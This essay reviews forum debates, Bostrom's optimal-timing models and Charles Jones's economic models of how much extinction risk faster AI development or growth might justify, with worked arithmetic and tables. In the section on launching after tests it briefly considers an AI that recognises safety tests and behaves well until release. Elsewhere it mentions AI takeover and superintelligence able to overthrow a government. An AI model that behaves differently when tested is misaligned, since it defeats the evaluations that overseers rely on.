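Forum users have argued at length about where the threshold should be. In *Winning the power to lose*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Grace (2025) argued that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Matthew Barnett, a self-described accelerationist, replied that the two camps also differ in their values, and asked how bad it would be if people lost their ageing parents because of a slowdown.

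Logan Riggs replied with a version of the break-even calculation. About 1% of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of doom by at least one percentage point. This is the simple formula with f = 1 and the death rate rounded up. Riggs, who put the chance of doom at about 10%, did not offer the calculation as an argument against every slowdown. He noted that people who cared mostly about their own young children would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points, or possibly 0.02, because children so rarely die.

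Michael Dickens objected that the rule holds only for someone who doesn't care at all about people not yet born. Riggs agreed, and said that valuing them would drastically lower the threshold. Barnett defended the narrower count by arguing that unborn people are merely potential, and their existence depends on choices people make now.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Most of that figure reflects the danger that a war or pandemic during the delay might leave powerful AI in worse hands. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.002 points. About 0.7% of people die each year, so he is in effect treating an existential catastrophe as roughly 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Someone who counts only existing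 people could also reach 0.1 points by setting f at 0.13.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at first found 0.1 far too high. He guessed that a government facing the choice directly would accept at most about 0.01 points of extinction risk to get AGI a year sooner. His guess weighed extinction only against a year of AI's benefits. Once Greenblatt explained that the 0.1 figure also included the dangers of waiting, Habryka agreed that it made sense.

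Greenblatt also thought 0.1 was closer than 1 to common sense, because people care more about their children growing up than about defeating old age. Barnett disagreed, pointing out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answered that people spend even less on stopping ageing. He suggested starting from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halving it to allow for people's concern for children, which gives roughly 0.1%. He had little faith in this method, and rightly so, because spending shows what people will pay for treatments they can already buy, and few have had the chance to buy a lower risk of extinction.

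The choice of threshold may matter less than these arguments suggest. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubts that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by half, or perhaps a third. If the same cuts applied to Barnett's 4%, the pause would remove 2 or 1.3 percentage points. With f = 1, the threshold for a two-year delay is about 1.5 points, so the pause meets it on the first estimate and narrowly misses it on the second. With f = 0.5, it meets the threshold on both. Barnett and Greenblatt could agree on the value of a life and still disagree about the pause, because they disagree about how much it would reduce the risk.

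### Would the rule lead to extinction anyway?

Another objection is that the 1% rule is reckless if people follow it consistently. Someone who always accepts an extra 1% risk of extinction to save a year would face a total risk of 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) after a hundred such choices. With the more accurate 0.76%, the total is still 53%.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats a step risk as if it were a state risk. On most accounts, humanity makes the transition to superintelligence only once. A bad outcome would leave nobody to make a second choice. If AI instead ends most deaths, hurrying by another year would save few lives. The 63% figure assumes that someone keeps accepting a 1% risk after the death rate that justified it has fallen. At the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, the same formula would allow at most 0.07 points of extra risk, and a hundred choices at that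 level would add up to about 7%.

The objection can be restated to fit a single transition. Suppose the risk is 60% today and would fall by 0.6 points a year, reaching zero in a century. That is less than the 0.76 points a year required at f = 1, so someone who applies the simple rule one year at a time launches at once and accepts a 60% chance of extinction that waiting a century would have removed. But nearly everyone alive today would die before the century was over, whereas an immediate launch would give them a 40% chance of a very long life. The people who would gain from waiting are almost all unborn, so this version of the objection repeats Dickens's point.

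Repeated choices are a more practical danger if AI arrives in stages. Suppose developers release ten increasingly capable systems, each with its own risk of extinction, and each time someone argues that a year's delay would let 62 million people die. Accepting a 1% risk each time adds up to a total risk of nearly 10%. But if each system would prevent only a tenth of deaths (f = 0.1), avoiding a year's delay justifies an extra risk of only 0.076 percentage points per system, or about 0.76 points for all ten.

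## When should superintelligence be launched for the sake of people alive today?

The one-year rule can help decide whether to wait another year, but not how many years to wait in total. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* addresses that question with a series of models. The first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The later ones add safety research, impatience, a better quality of life, risk aversion and safety tests. All of them count only people who already exist, and most of the results depend mainly on how fast those people are dying and how fast the danger from AI is falling.

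### Now or never

Bostrom thinks the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (just over 30). In the simplest model, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, and a failed launch kills everyone immediately. A launch with a probability x of failure therefore gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than the 40 years they would have without a launch as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

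If AI improved medicine but did not affect ageing, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be only 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, those 60 years would be worth 120 of today's, and the break-even risk would be 67%. Doubling the quality of a 1,400-year life would raise the break-even risk only from 97% to 98.6%.

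The 97% limit on the tolerable chance of misalignment assumes that failure means extinction. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from what people intended, might not kill everyone. The limit could then be higher, and he suggests it might be as high as 100%, provided the survivors would have lives worth living.

### How long to wait for safety research

Developers and governments can also launch later, after safety researchers have had more time. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of m0 = 1/40 (2.5%) a year before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of extinction starts at p0 and falls by a fraction s each year. The calculation treats time as continuous, so he converts s into r = −ln(1 − s), and the risk after t years is p0·e^(−r·t). If s is 10%, r is 0.105.

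A launch in t years then gives the average person this many years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × 1/m1

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the share of people who survive until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

The best moment to launch is when a little more waiting would gain exactly as much as it loses. Let p be the risk at that moment. Another year of waiting raises the chance of success by about r·p. People also live through that year, and an ordinary year is worth m1, or 1/1,400 of what success is worth. Against this, a fraction m0 of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. The gains and losses balance when

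r·p + m1 = m0·(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

The wait is the time that the risk takes to fall from p0 to this level. Setting p0·e^(−r·t) equal to it and solving for t gives

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best wait is zero.

If p0 is 50%, which is Irving's estimate of the chance that everyone dies, and s is 10%, the formula gives a launch after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. In the model, 21% of the people alive today die during the wait. The other 79% have an 81% chance of a successful launch. Compared with an immediate launch, waiting raises each person's chance of reaching the long life from 50% to 64% and average remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

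The table gives the best wait in years for other rates of safety progress and other starting risks.

| Safety progress a year (s) | Risk at a delayed launch | Wait if p0 is 20% | Wait if p0 is 50% | Wait if p0 is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
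| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If researchers halve the risk every year, they remove most of it within four years, and further waiting gains little. If they remove only 1% of it a year, a year's wait lowers a 50% risk to 49.5%, a gain of 0.5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, each of whom would have had a 50% chance of a long life with an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 1.25 points. The formula therefore gives an immediate launch at a 50% risk of killing everyone. For an initial risk (p0) of 50%, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when the yearly reduction in risk (s) is between 7% and 8%.

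If safety work achieves nothing (r = 0), the highest acceptable risk is 1 − m1/m0, the same 97% as in the now-or-never model. If the risk is higher than that, it is best never to launch.

The starting risk affects how long people should wait but not how much danger they should accept at the end of the wait, because p0 does not appear in the formula for p. With s at 10%, someone who starts from 80% should wait four and a half years longer than someone who starts from 50%, but both should launch at 19%. A pessimist and an optimist who agree about the speed of safety research can therefore agree on a safety standard for launching and disagree only about when developers will meet it. (Someone who thinks the risk is already below 19% would launch today.)

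### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three ways. The next table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time, assuming a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year. The last column applies the same assumptions to the choice between launching today and never launching.

| Model | Best wait | Risk at launch | Break-even risk, now or never |
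|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| And life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |
| And diminishing value of extra years (γ = 0.26) | 8.4 years | 21% | 61% |

The discount rate here reflects only impatience, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year today. Success is then worth 1.8 times as much as life without AI instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk for a now-or-never launch falls from 97% to 44%.

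Discounting the future also lengthens the best wait, because the distant centuries people might gain count for less, while the years they might soon lose count almost in full. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays, but it can. If safety progress is only 1% a year and the starting risk is 50%, a 3% discount rate changes the best wait from none to 29 years.

A better life after the launch shortens the optimal wait, but only up to a point. With the 3% discount rate, a life twice as good cuts the wait from 11.3 years to 6.7, a life ten times as good cuts it to 4.1, and an infinitely good one cuts it only to 3.6. Once life after the launch is much better than ordinary life, the timing depends only on the chance of getting that life, which safety research still improves.

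Quality of life after the launch also affects whether discounting lengthens or shortens the wait. If life is no better than it is now, discounting lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If it is twice as good, discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because people who discount the future want the better life soon.

The last change adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, although it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom therefore values x years of life (discounted, and adjusted for quality) at x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. He takes a γ of 0.26 from studies in health economics and also tries 0.15 and 0.35. A γ of 0.26 lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 8.4.

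A γ of 0.26 is quite mild. It implies that doubling someone's remaining life multiplies its value by 2^0.74, or 1.67, so they would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for the chance to double the time they had left. Many people would surely refuse. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death would have a γ of about 0.85, which reduces the original 97% to 42% even with no discounting. The studies measure how people value different lengths of life, but nobody can judge the value of a 500th year from experience.

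### Fast to AGI, then a brief pause

The basic model assumes that people can launch whenever they like and that safety research always progresses at the same rate. Both assumptions are unrealistic, so Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy, and he tries lengths of 0, 5, 10 and 20 years. Phase 2 is any pause between that point and full deployment.

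He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can probe the actual AGI under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Before then, they have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. He calls this speedup a "safety windfall" and expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year after that, and progress at roughly the Phase 1 rate for several more years. He expects very slow progress after that, when fundamental problems remain.

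Suppose the risk is 50% when AGI first exists. For four months researchers reduce it at a rate of 90% a year, which brings it to 23%. Over the next year they halve it, to 12%. Progress then slows to 10% a year. At that rate waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 19%, so it is best to launch after 16 months, at a risk of 12%. Steady progress of 10% a year led to a wait of more than nine years and a riskier launch.

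The windfall is also the reason for moving quickly through Phase 1. If a month spent studying a finished AGI removes more risk than a month spent preparing for it, people who want to live to see the launch should reach AGI sooner. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he lets decision-makers shorten Phase 1 as well as choose the pause, speeding up is best in many of his scenarios. In one example, AGI would arrive in five years by default, and a result of "−3.7 years" means launching 1.3 years from now.

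This depends on the windfall being real. If studying the finished system helped no more than earlier research did, progress would stay at 10% a year and the best pause would go back to 9.4 years. The model includes the safety research lost by shortening Phase 1, but not the other dangers of haste, such as governments having less time to prepare.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If he is right, little of Phase 1 may be left to shorten, and whether anyone can pause afterwards matters much more. He wants AI companies to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research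 secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the superintelligence, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He also doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and says the hope is that AI systems will find the answer themselves, which is close to hoping for the windfall.

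The world may also become more or less deadly during the pause. Bostrom thinks a sudden change is more likely to be for the worse, because systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or could provoke a major war. If the death rate doubled, the best pauses would be somewhat shorter. But if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, they might do best to wait 50 years before launching. They would face today's death rate for five years and a tenth of it for the next 45, which is about the same risk of dying as in nine and a half years at today's rate.

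That example shows how much the model depends on the assumption that ageing can't be cured any other way. Bostrom treats medical progress without AGI as a variation on the main results and gives no probability for it.

### Launching on the evidence of tests

In all of these models, the decision-maker knows how dangerous AI is, but in reality nobody does. Bostrom therefore builds a version in which the risk at the start of Phase 2 could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely, for an average of 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. If the remaining risk is 30%, the system has a 30% chance of failing the test.

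By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. The decision-maker should lower this estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. One test is weak evidence, but a very dangerous system will probably fail several in a row. The best plan is then to launch after enough passes and keep working after failures, instead of launching on a fixed date. Bostrom finds that testing always makes people better off on average, either because they can launch sooner or because they launch at a lower risk. The gains are small, partly because the tests are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

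The model assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail its tests. That assumption would not hold for a system that recognised the tests and behaved well until its release, so a run of passes would be false reassurance. The decision-makers also have to be willing to act on a failed test, which Bostrom considers crucial.

### People are not dying that fast

Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year before launch, about three times the world's actual rate of 0.76%. Bostrom gets the 2.5% by converting an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk. But most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away, so a constant rate counts many of those deaths too early. At 2.5% a year, 21% of people alive today would die during a wait of 9.4 years, when the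 true figure would be 7% or 8%.

With the actual death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable risk at launch is

(0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.0076 + 0.1054) = about 6%

instead of 19%. It would not stay at 6%, because today's population is getting older and the model does not let newborns join it. The death rate of people now alive will probably pass 1% within a decade or two, which would raise the acceptable risk to 8%. At a death rate of 1.5% it would be 12%. The death rate will not reach Bostrom's 2.5% for several decades.

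If the risk starts at 50%, this lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to roughly 16, and the risk at launch is then 8% to 10%. It also overturns the basic model's most surprising result, which was that with safety progress of only 1% a year, the best plan is to launch at once at a 50% risk. The best plan in that case is now to wait about a decade.

The correction does not change the 97% figure, which depends only on the average of 40 years and not on when people die. It also matters less once the model includes discounting and better lives. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the acceptable risk falls from 25% to 16%. In that version, much of the case for launching sooner comes from impatience for a better life, and it no longer depends mainly on the people who would die during a delay.

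An average also hides large differences between people. In the basic model, with s at 10%, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year would accept a 48% risk at launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the old and the sick would favour an earlier date. He thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because the old care about their grandchildren and the young about their grandparents.

In the basic model, the recommended wait gets shorter each year, so someone who reran it annually would eventually launch. After a year in which the risk falls by 10%, from 50% to 45%, the formula gives a wait of 8.4 years instead of 9.4. A reader of the paper's forum version had suggested that if each run counted only people alive at the time, the answer might be the same every year and the launch might never happen.

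The reader's objection is stronger with real death rates. Births keep the world's population younger than the group alive today as it ages, so people who repeated the calculation in year 16 would find a death rate below 1% and an acceptable risk of about 7%. They would delay the launch again, but only by a few years, because the risk would keep falling. Bostrom is more concerned about delay in practice. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may have its own reasons to wait.

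### Ninety-seven deaths for three long lives

The same reader objected mainly to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that definition, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving 1,400 years of life to the other 3%. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous. Yet it seems better than the first for anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. The reader argued that the first deal must therefore be monstrous too.

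Bostrom replied that 97% is only the level of risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy under the given assumptions, and was never meant as an acceptable level. The later models exist because the first one leaves so much out. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, which some people care about as well as equal chances.

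The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch in the basic timing model comes when the risk has fallen to 32%, and people gain an average of 774 more years of life. In the model's terms, that is as good as killing a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Bostrom is right that the 97% figure is not a recommendation, and people who quote it as one misuse it. His distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because launching a superintelligence is also an action. But this objection does not prove that every risky launch is wrong. A patient can reasonably accept an operation with a 32% risk of death, although nobody may kill 32 patients to cure 68 others. Whether a launch resembles the operation depends largely on consent, which a count of life-years does not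 include.

Other readers complained that the models treat death as the worst possible outcome. In them, a failed launch takes away only the years that people would otherwise have had. One reader suggested that the powerful might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk for launching now or never would fall from 97% to 49%, and the acceptable risk for a delayed launch would fall from 19% to 9%. If only one failure in ten were that bad and the rest were quick deaths, the acceptable risk for a delayed launch would be 17%. So for people alive today, outcomes worse than death change the best launch date much less than the correct death rate does, unless they make up a large share of possible failures.

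## How much extinction risk would faster economic growth justify?

Advanced AI could also make people much richer. In Bostrom's models, wealth matters only as part of the quality of life after the launch, but some economists make it central to their calculations. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year, five times the average US rate over the past 150 years.

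### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, a society can run an AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by g = 10% and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Once the society switches the AI off, consumption stays where it is. To keep the arithmetic simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at the start.

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth. US policymakers typically value a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might still live. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v.

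Running the AI for one more year then costs δ × v and gains g, both as a share of consumption. If δ is 1%, the cost is 1% × 6 = 6% and the gain is 10%, so it is worth running. But v rises as people get richer, because more consumption means less to them and more life means more. The society should stop when the cost has caught up with the gain, which happens when

v = g/δ

At these values, that is when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

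How soon this happens depends on the risk-aversion coefficient γ, which here applies to consumption and not, as in Bostrom's model, to years of life. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it is from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. In that case v = 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55, after 40 years of growth. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. A society with logarithmic utility should therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. (American incomes have grown about 18-fold since 1870.)

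If the AI is twice as dangerous, with δ at 2%, the first year brings an expected loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so the society should stop immediately. The answer changes when δ passes 1.67%, and nobody can estimate the risk nearly that precisely.

More risk-averse societies stop much sooner. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. That takes 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. At γ = 3, v reaches 10 after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

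Logarithmic utility also has a strange consequence that Jones does not discuss. If δ were 0.5%, then by the same formula the society should run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction, a higher chance than it should accept from an AI twice as dangerous. In return, consumption would reach 1.2 million times today's level. It seems implausible that people would accept so much extra risk for the last few doublings of consumption.

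The results are also sensitive to the assumption that v is six. In a later paper Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 a person, which lowers v to about 4.5. With δ at 2%, a society with logarithmic utility should then run the AI for five years and accept an extinction risk of nearly 10%, instead of stopping at once.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little risk

If γ is above 1, utility is bounded, so no amount of consumption can raise a person's well-being past a certain ceiling. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c. Today's consumption gives 6, twice as much gives 6.5, ten times as much gives 6.9 and infinite consumption gives 7. Death gives 0. Someone who gambles on infinite consumption therefore risks 6 to gain 1, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a fourth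 flat-screen television, which people need much less than more years to enjoy what they have.

In Jones's second model, society either never adopts AI or adopts it permanently, with a one-time chance that everyone dies immediately rather than a yearly one. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year. A planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, discounted at 1% after allowing for births. The table gives the break-even risks. The row for γ = 1.5 uses Jones's formula with the level of risk aversion that studies have measured in people, according to *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024).

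| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half of the 14% above, because even without AI, people would keep getting richer and would later reach much of the same well-being.

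The ceiling may not be fixed. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that an infinitely rich person today can probably live better than one could a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines, foods and devices. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 12, the 14% would become 50%. Advocates of speed could fairly say that a model in which money buys only more of today's goods leaves out most of what they hope for. But they would then need evidence of how much the new goods would improve life, which growth statistics do not measure well.

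### Longer lives count in the same units

Halving mortality raises the break-even risk much more than any amount of wealth does. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, it raises the risk from 4.9% to 29%. Extinction and medicine both change how many years people live, so the planner can weigh one directly against the other. Extra consumption only adds to well-being within each year, and that well-being is already close to its ceiling. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would still give 26%, so growth contributes very little to the 29%.

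In Jones's model, the risk of dying is the same at every age, so halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Halving real death rates would add only about eight years. For a person with 40 years left and a 1% discount rate, eight more years justify an extinction risk of about 14%. The corresponding figure for the doubled lifespan in Jones's model is 25%, but doubling lifespans would require slowing ageing.

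A lower discount rate can raise or lower the break-even extinction risk. Jones tries a rate of −0.45% after allowing for births. The rate can be negative because the planner counts newborns, so a growing population gives the future more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the break-even risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose and the people in it would have been rich anyway. The break-even risk approaches zero as the planner's discount rate for the whole future approaches zero.

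If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. Because deaths fall while the birth rate stays the same, the population grows faster forever. With so little discounting, this faster growth makes the future with AI worth about 11 times as much as the future without it.

Jones argues that the result does not depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year but everyone lives twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time, and a planner who doesn't discount should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. But this still requires room for twice as many people. If people who lived twice as long had half as many children, the population and the planner's total would stay the same. Longer lives would then justify no extinction risk, even though each person alive today might badly want to live longer.

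The planner's attitude to population size matters about as much as γ does. harsimony supposes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and also makes consumption infinite. The acceptable extinction risk is then 52% if the planner values every extra person equally, 36% if the value of extra people rises only with the logarithm of the population, and 8% if the planner is even more risk-averse.

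### The risk figures and the planner

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in the first model as "completely made up". The second model doesn't need them, because it gives a break-even risk that readers can compare with their own estimates. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At γ = 2, faster growth alone would not quite justify a 5% risk, while faster growth with a doubled lifespan would justify a 10% risk.

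Jones, like Bostrom, models a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones accepts that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could lower the break-even risk. If extinction is twice as bad as losing the lives everyone would have without AI, the break-even risk at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 2.5% for growth alone, and from 29% to 17% if mortality also halves.

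The planner also chooses one running time for everyone, though people at different consumption levels would want very different ones. With δ at 1% and γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should want the AI to run for 11 years, and someone who consumes twice the average should never want it switched on. The poor gain most from growth, which is a reason to favour it. But the formula can't be trusted far below American living standards. At γ = 2, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year, and is negative below that level, which would mean that billions of people are better off dead.

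### If society can wait

Jones's break-even risks apply to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. He points out that it may be better to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculation applies once the risk can't fall any further.

The option to wait greatly lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose γ = 2 and consumption becomes infinite if AI succeeds. A year of life is then worth 7 after a successful launch and 6 before it. At a combined rate of 2% for discounting and deaths, success is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Waiting a year forgoes 1 if AI would have succeeded. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk in that year, waiting also gains 35 times the risk. After allowing for the year that people live through even if AI later kills them, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 2.3%, compared with a break-even risk of 7.1% when the choice was now or never.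 If AI also halves mortality, the threshold is 5.7% with the option to wait and 30% without it. So even on assumptions that favour AI, a planner who can reduce the risk by waiting should not accept anything like 30%.

Houlden's extension makes the first model more realistic by spreading the risk over time and letting the economy grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With almost logarithmic utility, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. In some more risk-averse cases, the best running time becomes zero.

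He then considers a six-month pause on an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. If the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%, it makes society better off only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the cases where it makes society worse off, the loss is around 0.4%. Someone unsure which case applies might reasonably choose the pause, since the largest possible gain is about eight times the loss.

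Houlden also looked for the best pause length when the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. He concluded at first that a pause was worthwhile only if safety progress was fast and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported that his code had stopped at a local optimum, a choice that beats only the options close to it. The corrected code finds optimal pauses that are missing from the original table. The published table still has the old figures, so it isn't good evidence that risk-averse societies have no reason to pause.

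### Is 10% growth realistic?

Jones chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt. His more recent work suggests growth will take longer to speed up. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. Machines may do some tasks almost for free, but the tasks that still depend on people (the "weak links") then limit output. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and on fairly standard assumptions an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer.

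The size of this effect depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI did half of all human work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 18% at the degree of substitution Jones and Tonetti prefer. It would more than triple if tasks could replace one another more easily.

They simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a talk given five weeks later, presents updated simulations in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% by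 2040.

The slow case extrapolates from data that end in 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Jones and Tonetti also had to use ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a method they call "heroic". Still, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's reasoning about weak links while expecting AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly.

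Others think Jones is too cautious. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to weak links. If AI and robots could soon do every task, no weak links would remain, and the optimists would be right about growth.

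The choice between these forecasts affects the acceptable risk unevenly. The next table applies Jones's second model to different growth rates, with no change in mortality.

| Growth with AI | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 67% | 6.3% |

At γ = 2, increasing the growth AI brings from 2.5% to 10% matters a lot, but increasing it further to 30% hardly matters. So even if Bayesian Investor is right, a moderately risk-averse society should accept only slightly more risk than Jones calculated.

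The break-even risk also depends on when growth speeds up. The table assumes this happens on the day society adopts AI. If the risk came at once and 10% growth arrived 20 years later, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to just over 2%. Jones thinks the harms may well come first, because growth requires automating nearly every weak link, whereas an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one. His example is someone who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

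### Paying for safety

Society can also spend money to try to reduce the risk. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

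How much people should spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation includes only the interests of people already alive and assumes γ = 2.

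Since nobody knows the true figures, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how well spending reduces it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it, but at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. Allowing the risk to be as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

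The weak point is that Jones has no data on how effective the spending would be. Spending 8.1% of GDP would come to about $2.4 trillion a year in the United States, and safety researchers probably couldn't use even a tenth of that well. Jones's practical suggestion is a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which he thinks is easy to justify. He raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for it.

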